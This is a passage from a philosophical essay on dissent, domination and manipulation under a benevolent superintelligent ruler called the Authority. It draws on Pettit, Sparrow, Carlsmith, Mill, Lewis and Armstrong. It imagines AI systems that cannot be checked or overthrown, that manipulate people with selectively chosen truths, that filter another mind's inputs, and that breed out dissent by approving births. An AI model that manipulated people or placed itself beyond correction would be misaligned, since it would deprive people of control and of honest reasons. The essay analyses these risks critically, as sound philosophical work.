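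But the prude may refuse. He might think it wrong to read the book, even to keep someone else from reading it. Gibbard's rule waives his right for him because his ranking implies that he would gain, but a right that other people can waive for him isn't much of a right. If we require his agreement instead, the two men need a contract and someone to enforce it. The prude will be tempted to skip pages, and the lewd reader to borrow the book afterwards. To be sure that both kept their word, the society would have to watch them in their homes.

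The philosopher Toby Ord has developed the idea of such contracts more generally. Ord, in *Moral Trade*, compares them to two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's. People with different moral views can also make a swap that leaves each of them thinking their own view better satisfied. An online reference entry, also called *Moral trade*, gives the example of Greg, who wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul, who wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Greg gives 1% of his income to charity. We can add some invented numbers:

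| | Value of the other's promise | Cost of own promise | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Paul | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Greg and Paul each have numbers that measure how good things are by his own values. Nobody has to compare Greg's numbers with Paul's, and neither man has to admit that the other is right about meat or poverty.

Greg's half of this bargain would be worthless in a post-scarcity society, because there would be no poor people to give to. But people could still bargain with their company and with how they live. Suppose Agnes is a wonderful singer who refuses to perform for people who don't work, and forty people in Felix's heaven long to hear her. They could agree to lay stone with her one day a week if she sings for them once a month. They would then live a little more as she thinks they should, without her forcing any of them.

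Trades like this require trust. The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (jefftk, 2014) raises the problem of whether the other side will do what they promised. Its title points to another problem, whether they would have done it anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat for his health, in which case Greg's money bought nothing. If Paul agreed, an honest avatar could report whether he ate meat, but it would be much harder to establish what he would have eaten without the deal.

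Payment can also encourage people to do things that others hate. If Randall's neighbours offered to pay him to stop beating his doll of Joyce, he might order ten more dolls and ask for a payment for each one. The society could refuse to enforce such payments when a person started the behaviour in order to be paid, but it would then have to judge people's motives.

And Agnes can trade only because she sings. If she had a poor voice and a bad temper, she would hold her value just as deeply but have nothing to offer. She might also refuse to trade on principle. Someone who thinks idleness degrades people may feel complicit if she entertains listeners who are still idle six days out of seven.

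### Four answers to whose values prevail

Suppose the society has a thousand members, Agnes and 999 people who like being served by machines. It could settle their disagreement by taking a majority vote or summing preferences, by giving each person a veto, by bargaining, or by giving each person a protected sphere.

A majority vote goes against Agnes by 999 to 1. Adding up everyone's distress would take account of how strongly she feels, but this may not help her. If losing the machines would cause each of the others 10 points of distress and keeping them causes her 500, a ban would cause 9,990 points to prevent 500. This method could even take away what she has. Suppose closing her valley would also cause her 500 points of distress, and each of the others finds the valley faintly irritating, at 1 point each. Their total of 999 outweighs her 500, so the valley would close. The same method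 would ban the machines for everyone if her distress at them reached 10,000 points, which would reward people for cultivating or exaggerating their distress.

An individual veto protects whoever prefers things as they are, so it helps a lone dissenter only if she wants to prevent a change. If the machines are already running, any one of the 999 others can stop Agnes from switching them off. If nobody has switched them on yet, she can keep them off forever while the others go hungry.

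Bargaining would give each person some influence over the outcome. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains, compared with what each would have if the talks failed. Suppose people are negotiating over the share of days, s, on which everyone lives without machines. Agnes gains s and each of the others gains 1 − s, and if the talks fail they all get nothing. Nash's rule maximises

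s(1 − s)⁹⁹⁹,

which gives s = 1/1,000, or one day without machines roughly every three years. If we treated the disagreement as one between two doctrines and gave each doctrine one seat, the rule would maximise s(1 − s), and everyone would spend half their days without machines. Agnes therefore has a lot to gain from how the society counts the parties.

Agnes also depends on the assumption that everyone gets nothing if the talks fail. If the others would instead keep their machines, they have no reason to give up even one day, and she gets nothing. Bargaining helps a lone dissenter only when others need her agreement, or when the society treats them as if they did.

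Bargaining can still help when a concession matters a lot to one side and little to the other. For example, Agnes might hear music from a nearby heaven while she works, and the people there would hardly notice if they moved it. In return, she might stop carving reproachful slogans on the road they use.

With protected spheres, Agnes has the final say over her own body, time and home, and she and her companions have it over the valley. People who find the valley irritating can't vote to close it, and Agnes doesn't need to be useful or charming to keep it. But she has no say over the heavens. Of the four answers, this is the safest for someone with few allies, and it can be combined with the others. Neighbours can bargain over what they control, and a majority can make the rules that a shared square needs.

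### Meddling and its limits

Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, defends protected spheres against people who would override them to make the world better. Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also have reason to replace people with whatever produced happiness most efficiently. He thinks we should be nicer than that, partly by giving other people's preferences some weight of their own, even when we don't share them.

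Carlsmith asks us to imagine a group of humans who are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money on making paperclips and stacking them in their backyards. Liberals would normally leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector or a man who watches bad television while drunk. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do in a space that properly belongs to them. Because the whole world includes everyone's backyard, anyone who cares how good the world is will tend to have some meddling preferences.

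Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are so hard-working and well organised that they come to own most of the galaxies without cheating or threatening anyone. Everyone else still has plenty of room. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from a world where the paperclip lovers had killed people and taken their things. People may use force to defend themselves against murderers, but they may do no more than compete with neighbours who want to use unclaimed resources differently.

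Agnes could accept this whole description and apply it to the heavens, which she considers lawful and friendly but a colossal waste of human life. On Carlsmith's view, she may compete with them for recruits but may not attack them. The others owe her the same restraint if they think cutting stone by hand wastes her talents.

Respecting people's boundaries still allows outsiders to step in when there is a victim inside. Carlsmith says that nobody may abuse a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn, or harm digital minds on a home computer if such minds can suffer. Randall's doll has no feelings, so beating it harms no such victim, however unpleasant the neighbours find it.

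One commenter on the essay objected that it is very hard to decide which boundaries to respect. A tall building blocks a neighbour's sunlight, so a neighbour who dislikes new housing can claim to be defending their own property. If a powerful AI protected boundaries above all else, people would have an incentive to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary. Agnes, for example, might claim that merely knowing about the heavens invades her mind. Carlsmith admits that the details are difficult and that he has no settled theory. He also accepts that respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future, since people could respect every boundary in a world without love or joy.

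### The rights of an unreasonable citizen

All of this assumes that Agnes will respect the boundaries, and she may not. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), calls citizens reasonable if they are willing to offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do, and if they accept that thoughtful people can disagree about how to live. He argues that the basic terms of a society have to be justifiable to reasonable citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy, but not to people who reject the equal freedom of others. He compares containing doctrines that reject basic freedoms to containing war and disease.

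Agnes is "unreasonable" in the sense used here if she would force people out of the heavens given the chance. She can believe that the heavens ruin people and still be reasonable, as long as she would use only persuasion to empty them. Foolish or unpopular views don't make someone unreasonable in this sense, and neither does Mercen's wish for rulers to answer to the people they rule. A society that used the word for every stubborn critic would be abusing it.

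People who really are unreasonable have no veto over the basic terms, but Jonathan Quong argues in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004) that they remain citizens and keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship. They have no right to be unreasonable, because for Quong rights exist to protect people as free and equal members of a fair society, and so don't cover attempts to destroy that standing for others. If Agnes tries to sabotage the machines, the society may stop her, but it must still give her a fair trial and medical care, and let her go on living in her valley if she can do so without endangering anyone.

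The difficult cases lie between holding a belief and acting on it. Suppose Agnes never damages a machine herself but publishes a book arguing that someone should. Quong's view would allow the society to restrict speech aimed at taking away other people's basic rights. The case for restricting her book is strong if a hundred armed readers are waiting for instructions, but weak if it has only a few readers who are unlikely to act on it. A powerful society can usually wait, because it can protect the machines without silencing her.

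### If the lone dissenter is right

Agnes may be right about work, but none of these answers depends on whether she is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace. They argue that even this society could miss most of the value it might have had, because of a mistake its members don't notice. It might treat digital minds badly, for example, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors, so that one very low factor greatly reduces the total. Several small shortfalls can also greatly reduce it. A society that scored 90% on each of ten factors would achieve 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the possible value.

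Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with grave wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, that often even the victims didn't recognise as wrong. So the disagreement of 999 people with Agnes is weaker evidence against her than it seems. It isn't evidence for her either, because lone dissenters also contradict each other, so most of them must be wrong about something.

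The essay describes two ways a society might still end up close to the best it could achieve. Its members might converge on the right moral view and act on it, or those who hold that view might compromise with everyone else. In a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the same writers doubt that most people will converge. They have more hope for compromise and trade between groups, but warn that threats could destroy much of the gains from trade.

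Compromise has the great advantage that nobody has to know in advance who is right, but it suits some values much better than others. Someone who thinks the universe needs more music can make a great deal of music with a thousandth of the universe. Agnes wants nobody to live off machines. If she is right, running a thousandth of the universe her way leaves almost all of the wrong in place, so only convergence would give her what she wants.

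That is a strong reason to protect her freedom to persuade others, even while stopping her from imposing her values on them. She should be free to publish, to visit any heaven that admits visitors, and to invite people to spend a month in the valley. Felix doesn't have to listen to her, but if he wants to, the people who run his heaven shouldn't be able to stop him.

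## Objecting to being ruled by a benevolent power

Suppose the Authority gives Agnes everything she can fairly ask for. Mercen would still object to the Authority being the one who decides, because she has these things only by its choice and it could choose differently tomorrow.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this objection furthest. He calls his view republican, after the Roman republic, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree:

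| Account | What makes a choice unfree | Is a slave free if the master never interferes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Hobbes | An obstacle that blocks the option the person wants | Yes |
| Isaiah Berlin | Other people's interference with any of the options | Yes |
| Republican | Another agent's power to interfere with any of the options | No |

Berlin saw that on an account of freedom like Hobbes's, a prisoner could become free just by learning to enjoy prison. He therefore required every door to be open, including the ones a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If a doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes, people get through only because he lets them, even if he has never shut one. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions has this kind of control over what she says. Another of Pettit's examples, which Prospect recounts,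 is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has power over her but denies her nothing.

Pettit uses "domination" to mean one agent's uncontrolled power to interfere with another's choices, where interference includes penalties and deception as well as force. He thinks it matters most that people are secure in their basic liberties, such as speech, association and movement. They are secure enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them. This "eyeball test" depends on whether people have such reasons, however boldly they act. Mercen argues with the avatar as if she were a student at a thesis defence, but he has every reason to be careful, and he decides early on that running for help would be unsafe.

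### A ruler who keeps every promise

We can apply Pettit's account to the Authority as follows:

1. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it can interfere with the choice at will and the person has no control over that power.
2. The Authority can interfere with any choice Mercen makes, and neither he nor anyone else can stop it.
3. So the Authority dominates Mercen, however well it behaves.
4. A person is unfree to the extent that another agent dominates them.
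5. Therefore Mercen is unfree, however well the Authority behaves.

A defender of the Authority might reject the second premise because the Authority asks for consent. If I ask a friend to hide my cigarettes, and she returns them whenever I tell her to, she interferes with my smoking but doesn't dominate me. Mercen seems to have the same control over his own mind, which the Authority won't read without his permission. But the Authority made that rule, chose its exceptions for births and abusive homes, and could add another at any time. If my friend refused to return my cigarettes, I could take them back, but Mercen has no way to make the Authority keep its rule.

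In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's account against the hope that a superintelligent AI would be safe if it cared about us. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets. He allows that an AI might ask people what they want and then do it. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens who aren't convinced must be able to restrain them, as a last resort by overthrowing them. A friendly superintelligence could give excellent reasons, but nobody could overthrow it. Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it at all.

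That advice comes too late for Mercen, who already has a ruler. The argument also doesn't show that being ruled has made his life worse overall. The Authority has ended hunger and disease, and freedom from domination is only one good among several. Sparrow himself accepts that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they are giving up.

### Whether anyone escapes domination

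Every society contains power that someone could abuse. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated. If all my neighbours united against me, I couldn't resist them, and no institution could rule this out, because the people running it could unite too. If domination is defined this way, Mercen would have no special complaint against the Authority.

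Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies by distinguishing an agent that has the power to interfere from one that might come to exist. My neighbours don't dominate me if they have never thought of acting together, but a café full of hostile racists would if I walked in and each knew that the others would help throw me out. The Authority is already a single mind that knows its own power, so Kolodny's objection doesn't help it.

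The objection means that Mercen can't sensibly demand a world without power. If the Authority vanished, gangs might dominate him, and any government strong enough to stop them would be strong enough to dominate him too. He can still demand that the people who live under a power share control of it.

Kolodny thinks that people mainly object to being another person's inferior. He holds that only human beings can stand in this relation, because it makes no sense to rank an individual below a collective body. If we extend this to artificial minds, the Authority looks rather good by Kolodny's standard. No human being rules Mercen any longer, everyone lives under the same power, and the avatars don't despise anyone. This is a real gain, since much of the misery of being ruled has come from rulers' contempt. But Pettit replies that a slave objects mainly to the master's power, and that the low rank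 follows from it. Mercen also objects to power. He asks whether the avatar would bring his students back if he told her to, and he would get the same answer from a ruler who greatly admired him.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose the Authority promises Mercen that it will never enter his classroom again. Nobody could punish it for breaking the promise, but it would still be obliged to keep it, just as it is wrong to break a promise made to a dying friend without witnesses. The promise would give Mercen a right to complain if the Authority broke it, and only he could release the Authority from it.

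A promise can also give its maker a practical reason to keep it. The Authority tells Randall that it has locked itself into some policies, such as never lying, because people would worry forever if it broke them once. But that reason holds only if people would find out, and a power that can do anything could make them forget. Pettit notes that fear of losing other people's esteem can sometimes restrain the powerful without help from the law. The Authority has no feelings, so shunning it would not restrain it.

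Even a sincere promise therefore does not refute the second premise. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Constitutions restrain governments better than such a promise does because soldiers, judges and clerks can refuse to carry out an illegal order. The Authority does all its own work, so there is nobody who can refuse.

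Perhaps the Authority could change itself so that it could never want to break its word. Sparrow thinks that only this kind of impossibility would preserve our freedom, but he doubts that a mind with such fixed limits would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. I think Luck is right about this. But Mercen couldn't check whether the change had happened, or whether the Authority had kept a way to undo it.

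We can test any arrangement that limits the Authority's power by asking who could reverse it. If the Authority could reverse it alone, its self-restraint is only a policy. If a citizens' council also had to agree, and the Authority had lost the ability to act without it, the citizens would have some control. A second superintelligence with a veto might be a stronger check, but not if the Authority built it and the two always agreed.

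### Giving up the power to intervene

Luck gives Sparrow a different reply: we shouldn't want to be completely free of domination. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one version, humanity's AI can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity wipes out or dominates everyone else. In the other, the AI steps in and stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with having a power that interferes only when that is right.

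Luck adds that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, so anyone who would be glad to learn that a perfectly good God existed has to reject one of the argument's premises. He also mentions Anca Gheaus's argument that parents can't give children proper care and intimacy without some power to dominate them. But children grow up, and courts can remove a cruel parent, whereas Mercen will never outgrow the Authority and no court can remove it.

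Luck's example shows that somebody should be able to stop an atrocity, but not that this protector should be beyond anyone's control. Police officers can protect people and still be liable to arrest. Control by citizens alone would have failed in Luck's example, however, because humanity would have used a veto over its AI to continue the attack. A check on a protector is likely to fail when the only people who hold it are the ones the protector needs to restrain, so some of the control should belong to outsiders or to the possible victims.

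In Stuart Armstrong's story *The Adventure*, superintelligences called the Powers oversee a happy and varied human world. A newly created mind named Boon tries to work out what an ideal human society would be, using one part of itself to model human beings and another to design a world for them. The modelling part asks about people who object to the Powers simply because they rule, and the designing part answers that people can influence the Powers through political contests. The modelling part then asks about those who want complete and permanent independence. After some thought, the designing part decides that the Powers shouldn't rule out all later intervention, in case the independents "went bad".

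Boon discovers that another mind, Prometheus333, has been selecting what Boon sees, with permission, to make it more favourable to human independence. Boon reached its conclusion in spite of this pressure. But the two minds then agree to compromise by adopting shared values about independence, which give more weight to Prometheus333's values (56%) than to Boon's (37%), with the remaining 7% going to the average view of others.

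I think Boon's first conclusion was right about cases such as the independents' great-grandchildren building a weapon to use on their neighbours, or torturing anyone who tries to leave. The victims never agreed to go without protection, and the founders had no right to give it up for them. But "went bad" could also mean that the independents had become poor, superstitious or unhappy in ways the Powers disliked. The need to rescue victims doesn't justify keeping a power to correct people who are harming nobody else.

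The Powers could publish a short list of conditions for returning, such as an attack on outsiders or cruelty to people who can't escape. A panel that included independents, but not as a majority, could decide whether those conditions held. Someone who wants permanent independence would still object, because the Powers could ignore the panel. The Powers might reduce this risk by moving far away and giving the panel the only means of calling them back, but help might then arrive too late. The society has to choose how much protection to give up for independence, and the independents can fairly accept a greater risk for themselves than for their children.

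### What Mercen could demand

Mercen may have to accept that the Authority will continue to exist, but he can still ask for a hearing that might change its decisions. In a passage Sparrow quotes, Pettit suggests that a decision stops being arbitrary when the people it affects can contest it more or less effectively. The Authority promises to listen to petitions and says it may change its mind. Mercen suspects petitioning is like the old empire's authorised protests, and he can't tell from the Authority's patience whether he is wrong.

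The political contests in *The Adventure* show how hard it can be to tell how much control people have. Grant, who died in our own time and was revived, wins an important victory when he persuades humanity, after a nine-year campaign, to settle the smaller worlds of the solar system. But Boon reasons that such contests suit the Powers as long as the chances of each outcome are set so that humanity flourishes on average. If the Powers set the odds, people may decide a particular case without having much control over the general direction. Mercen should ask for some decisions that the Authority doesn't make at all. For example, a jury of citizens could decide certain petitions, and the Authority could commit to carrying out the verdicts. It could still ignore a verdict, but everyone would see that it had done so.

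He can also ask for reasons. The Authority is fairly good at giving them, and it admits to Mark that its rule on births violates autonomy. However, it tells Randall that it has no laws and can treat each case on its merits, which makes its reasons hard to test. If it refuses Mercen something it gave Agnes, he has no rule to cite. The Authority should therefore publish the principle behind each refusal and explain any exception.

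An exemption would let Mark live under different rules from everyone else. In *The Adventure*, the Powers make sure that people know important truths at the back of their minds, but a small group has earned the right to hold false beliefs after a long and rigorous process. Britain has exempted Sikhs who wear turbans from its motorcycle helmet law since 1976. Such exemptions are easiest to defend when the person who asks for one bears most of the risk. Exempting Mark from the rule on births is harder to defend, because a child would bear much of the risk. If the Authority lets him have children without a petition, it should still be able to protect them from abuse.

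Finally, Mercen can refuse contact. The Authority already offers a version of this, since avatars disappear if asked and don't appear on Old Earth unless someone summons them. But 'spians would still fill the empty seats in his class. A proper refusal would keep them out and end any observation of him that wasn't needed to protect others. Nobody might then notice if he fell down the stairs, but he could reduce that danger by naming a friend who may call for help on his behalf.

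Meeting these demands would not make Mercen free in Pettit's full sense, because the Authority would be granting all of them. But domination comes in degrees. Kolodny likewise holds that inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are limited or easy to escape. If Mercen can send the Authority away and take its refusals to a jury, it has less control over his daily life than if it answered only to itself.

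### When dissent is evidence

A society might grant such demands out of kindness and still assume that Mercen is wrong. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that dissent is useful to the people who reject it. The dissenter may be right, and people who silence him assume that they can't be mistaken. He may be partly right and supply something the common opinion has missed. Even if he is entirely wrong, people who never have to answer him will forget the reasons for their own view and hold it as a prejudice.

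Mill gives the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered gentler and wiser than almost anyone of his time. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed they threatened to break up society. Mill argues that good intentions and great intelligence didn't protect Marcus from a terrible mistake, and he had nobody above him to correct it.

The Authority's defenders could answer that it is wiser than Marcus Aurelius and everybody else. If so, Mercen probably has little to teach it about medicine. But he knows better than it does what it is like to live under its power, particularly since it can't read his mind. And because the Authority is a single intelligence, every avatar that checks its reasoning may share any blind spot it has.

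Mercen complains that the Authority can predict his objections. It may well be able to, but predicting an objection doesn't answer it. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, so Mercen should present his own case to the citizens, without an avatar summarising it.

Taking him seriously would also mean saying in advance what would change the Authority's mind. Suppose it says that children would suffer if people made their own decisions about births. It could let one willing low heaven make those decisions for twenty years, while still removing children from danger, and announce beforehand what results would lead it to extend the arrangement. If it can't name any result that would count against its rule, it is hearing his objection only out of courtesy.

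We could also learn from the Authority's record whether it listens to petitions. Ten thousand refusals in a row wouldn't settle this, because it may have been right every time. We would learn more from the decisions it later reversed for reasons of its own. Suppose there were fifty of these, and petitioners had pointed out the problem beforehand in forty. The Authority would then have been dismissing good arguments, and should give more weight to the petitions it is refusing now.

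Tests like this can't cover all of Mercen's objection, because he would want a say even if the Authority made no mistakes. The society can still ask contented citizens whether they would want a say too after hearing his case. If many would, their contentment doesn't mean they approve of how the Authority governs. If hardly any would, Mercen is wrong about what most people want, though he may still be right about what they ought to want.

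### Choosing the values of later people

Dissent can reveal a society's mistakes only while some people are still able to disagree. A power that shapes each new generation might end dissent without silencing anybody. C. S. Lewis feared something like this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation with enough scientific knowledge to decide the values of everyone born after it, and called the few people with this power "conditioners". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how people would use them.

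Lewis contrasts a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about, with old birds teaching young ones to fly. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is like the old birds if he believes it himself, and like the poultry-keeper if he doesn't but thinks such sons are useful. Lewis thought that only an objective morality, binding on both teacher and pupil, could stop this kind of influence from being tyranny.

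In *On the Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith responds to C.S. Lewis's argument that shaping people's values is tyranny unless an objective morality guides it. He objects that if no such morality exists, this would make all parents tyrants. A small child has no settled values for its parents to consult, so they have to shape it somehow. He also distinguishes between creating a person and altering one. Suppose I can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. If I create Bob, I haven't broken into Alice's house and rewritten her mind. Nor is Bob a slave because I knew what he would choose. He can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and all of our values have causes that we didn't choose.

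This seems right about Bob, but Carlsmith accepts that people could still tyrannise the future without brainwashing anyone. A dictator might fill it with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Pettit's account helps explain what is wrong with this. If I create Bob and then die, I no longer have any power over him, but the dictator's regime would go on ruling the people he created, whom he chose partly because they wouldn't resist it.

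The Authority could do the same, because it approves births and will still be there when the children grow up. If it approved only births likely to produce contented citizens, there might be no one like Mercen left after a few generations. Every hearing would remain open, but nobody would come, and the Authority could sincerely report that it had no critics.

The Authority can't avoid this danger by having no influence. Someone has to teach the children, and Carlsmith points out that leaving everything to nature is no safer in principle, since nature also produced smallpox. He recommends great caution, and becoming much wiser as a civilisation before making irreversible choices about the future. For the Authority, this would mean never counting a child's likely loyalty as a reason to approve a birth. Citizens should be able to inspect how it decides on births, and people who disagree with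 it should help run the schools. If dissent still died out, the society would have to find out why before treating its absence as agreement.

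## The difference between honest persuasion and manipulation

A society that leaves Mercen free to dissent may still hope to change his mind. Honest persuasion means trying to change it with reasons and evidence the speaker believes are sound, while leaving the hearer able to judge and reject them. The avatar does this when she tells Mercen that people choose their own heavens, and he drops his complaint that the Authority would choose for them. If she had wept and told him that his stubbornness was making his students miserable, most of us would call it manipulation, even though she would have used only words.

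Philosophers disagree about what makes the tears manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with examples of what Irving might do after failing to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, yet none replaces Tonya's values wholesale, as the dean's brainwashers replaced Beth's.

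In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein first distinguishes manipulation from coercion, lies and deception. Coercion uses force or the threat of it, usually openly. A liar says something he doesn't believe so that someone else will believe it. A person can also deceive without lying, like a seller who boasts that a house has needed no repairs in ten years but doesn't mention the many it will need in the next six months. Other cases are harder to place, such as Sunstein's example of a father who urges his grown child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and adding that he may not live much longer. The child may feel manipulated even if every word is true.

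### Five accounts and their counterexamples

Some manipulation works through the victim's reason. When Irving threatens to sulk, Tonya thinks about his sulking and decides that defying him isn't worth it. So manipulation can't be defined as influence that bypasses reason, although that would describe subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, because someone would buy a drink without ever having considered whether they wanted it. Widening the definition to any influence that isn't a reason would cover too much, including frightening pictures on cigarette packets, asking a bully to imagine being the victim, and wearing a suit to an interview.

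The philosopher Moti Gorin gives a sharper counterexample. A politician named Jones drops biblical references into his speeches so that religious conservatives will take him for one of their own. He is manipulating these voters, but his plan works only if they can reason. They have to notice the references, infer that he is like them, and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a shop that plays slow music to make customers linger, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because everyone in the house notices the nagging. Some defenders of the definition reply that the manipulator hides an intention instead of the influence, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

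Noggle's own view, first proposed in 1996, is that manipulation is trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong, for example by giving them a false belief, making their fear disproportionate, or drawing their attention to something that hardly matters. Iago does this to Othello in Shakespeare's play, giving him false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unjustified jealousy. Supporters of this view disagree about whose standards should be used to judge whether someone has been tricked. A preacher who terrifies children with hell because he believes in it tricks them by an atheist's standards but not by his own.

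Nagging is again a hard case, because the teenager's parents know exactly what a phone costs and why they are buying it. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, and that doing so is also a mistake. This seems right about the smoker whose friends wear him down. But if a parent calmly decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, the teenager has still manipulated them.

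Other philosophers focus on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that resisting would be unreasonable. Iago is a counterexample, since he manipulates Othello without pressuring him, but most defenders of the view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. We could say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which would cover most of the examples but wouldn't explain why we use one word for both.

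In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude. He grants that the trickery view handles many standard cases but argues that it fails in the most important ones. On his view, manipulators don't care whether their method shows the hearer any reason to do what they want. The teenager doesn't care whether nagging shows that the phone is worth buying, and Jones doesn't care whether quoting the Bible shows that he would govern well. Klenk's account also fits software that tries thousands of screen designs and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest, even though the software has no plan to mislead anyone.

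Sincere manipulators are a counterexample to Klenk's view that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons. Suppose a mother believes that guilt teaches children what they owe their parents, and takes great care to make her son feel as guilty as she thinks he ought to. She cares whether her method reveals reasons, but her son, who already visits every week, could fairly call it a guilt trip.

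The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of conditions will cover every case of manipulation, and that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a machine. Anne Barnhill suggests that we can often skip the definition, find the feature that made someone complain, and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks a rough definition is enough for it. A society can follow this advice with Mercen by forbidding its agents to frighten him, wear him down or mislead him, without first settling what these have in common.

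### Sound arguments from a manipulator

Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which helps explain how someone can manipulate with good arguments. Suppose an official finds Mercen's petitions tiresome and wants him off Old Earth. She studies what moves him and gives him three sound arguments for a middle heaven: his old students are there, the debates are better, and the library is complete. She chose these arguments only because they would work, and would have sent a forged letter from a student if she had thought it would work better.

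Mercen has reason to care about this even though nothing she told him was false. He assumes she told him what matters most, but she was choosing whatever would persuade him, and this time that happened to be the same thing. If a falsehood would persuade him better next month, she will tell him one. But the source of an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. If he discovers her motive, he should stop trusting her choice of topics, check the three claims himself, and ask someone else what she left out.

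### Manipulation in a good cause

It makes sense to ask whether the Authority may ever manipulate Mercen for his own good only if manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it, and thinks a manipulative act can be good, for instance when it gets a husband or wife to reduce a serious health risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone would blame him, but it still seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one. This suggests that manipulation always needs a justification and sometimes has one.

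In another version, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Mercen's lonely evenings are a little like this. If he has decided on reflection to stay, a friend who exaggerates how dull the heavens are is at least helping him keep to that decision. The Authority would be using his loneliness to defeat the decision if it exaggerated how pleasant the heavens are.

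Massimo Renzo explains that a manipulator uses someone's own ability to choose as a tool for the manipulator's ends, even when the end is the victim's happiness, so good intentions don't remove the problem. The Authority also lacks the usual excuse of urgency. The interrogator has minutes before the bomb explodes, whereas the Authority has unlimited time, can answer any question, and faces no urgent loss if Mercen disagrees for another ten years.

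### What a helpful explainer leaves out

Suppose the society bans manipulation but allows explanation. Stuart Armstrong came to doubt that anyone can draw the line between them without relying on their own values. He starts by noting that almost any AI would have a motive to influence people. It may need them to do something, or its goals may involve their states of mind, as a friendly AI's would if it wanted them to be happy.

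Armstrong then imagines a completely well-meaning AI that knows far more than we do and wants to tell us something important. It has to simplify, so it will omit details that don't matter and some that arguably do, stress whatever helps us understand its position, and play down whatever would confuse us. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Requiring the AI to tell the truth isn't enough to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, because people can mislead each other with true statements, and a speaker who tells the whole truth can still influence the hearer by choosing the order of the facts.

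The remaining difference is whether the hearer ends up understanding the situation better. Armstrong thinks understanding is hard to measure. Rewarding an AI for producing it also means rewarding the AI for aiming at a particular state of mind in us, which is much of what worried us about manipulation. He concludes that there is no sharp boundary between explanation and manipulation. But extreme manipulation is still clearly different from explanation, so we can ban particular practices. An AI whose values were close to ours would also have less need to manipulate us.

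The avatar's conversation with Mercen shows the problem. There are countless facts about the heavens, and she can tell him only one at a time, so she has to choose where to begin. If she begins with the end of hunger and mentions the actors later, he hears about the actors as something he must accept in return for something wonderful. If she begins with the actors, he might hear about the end of hunger as a bribe.

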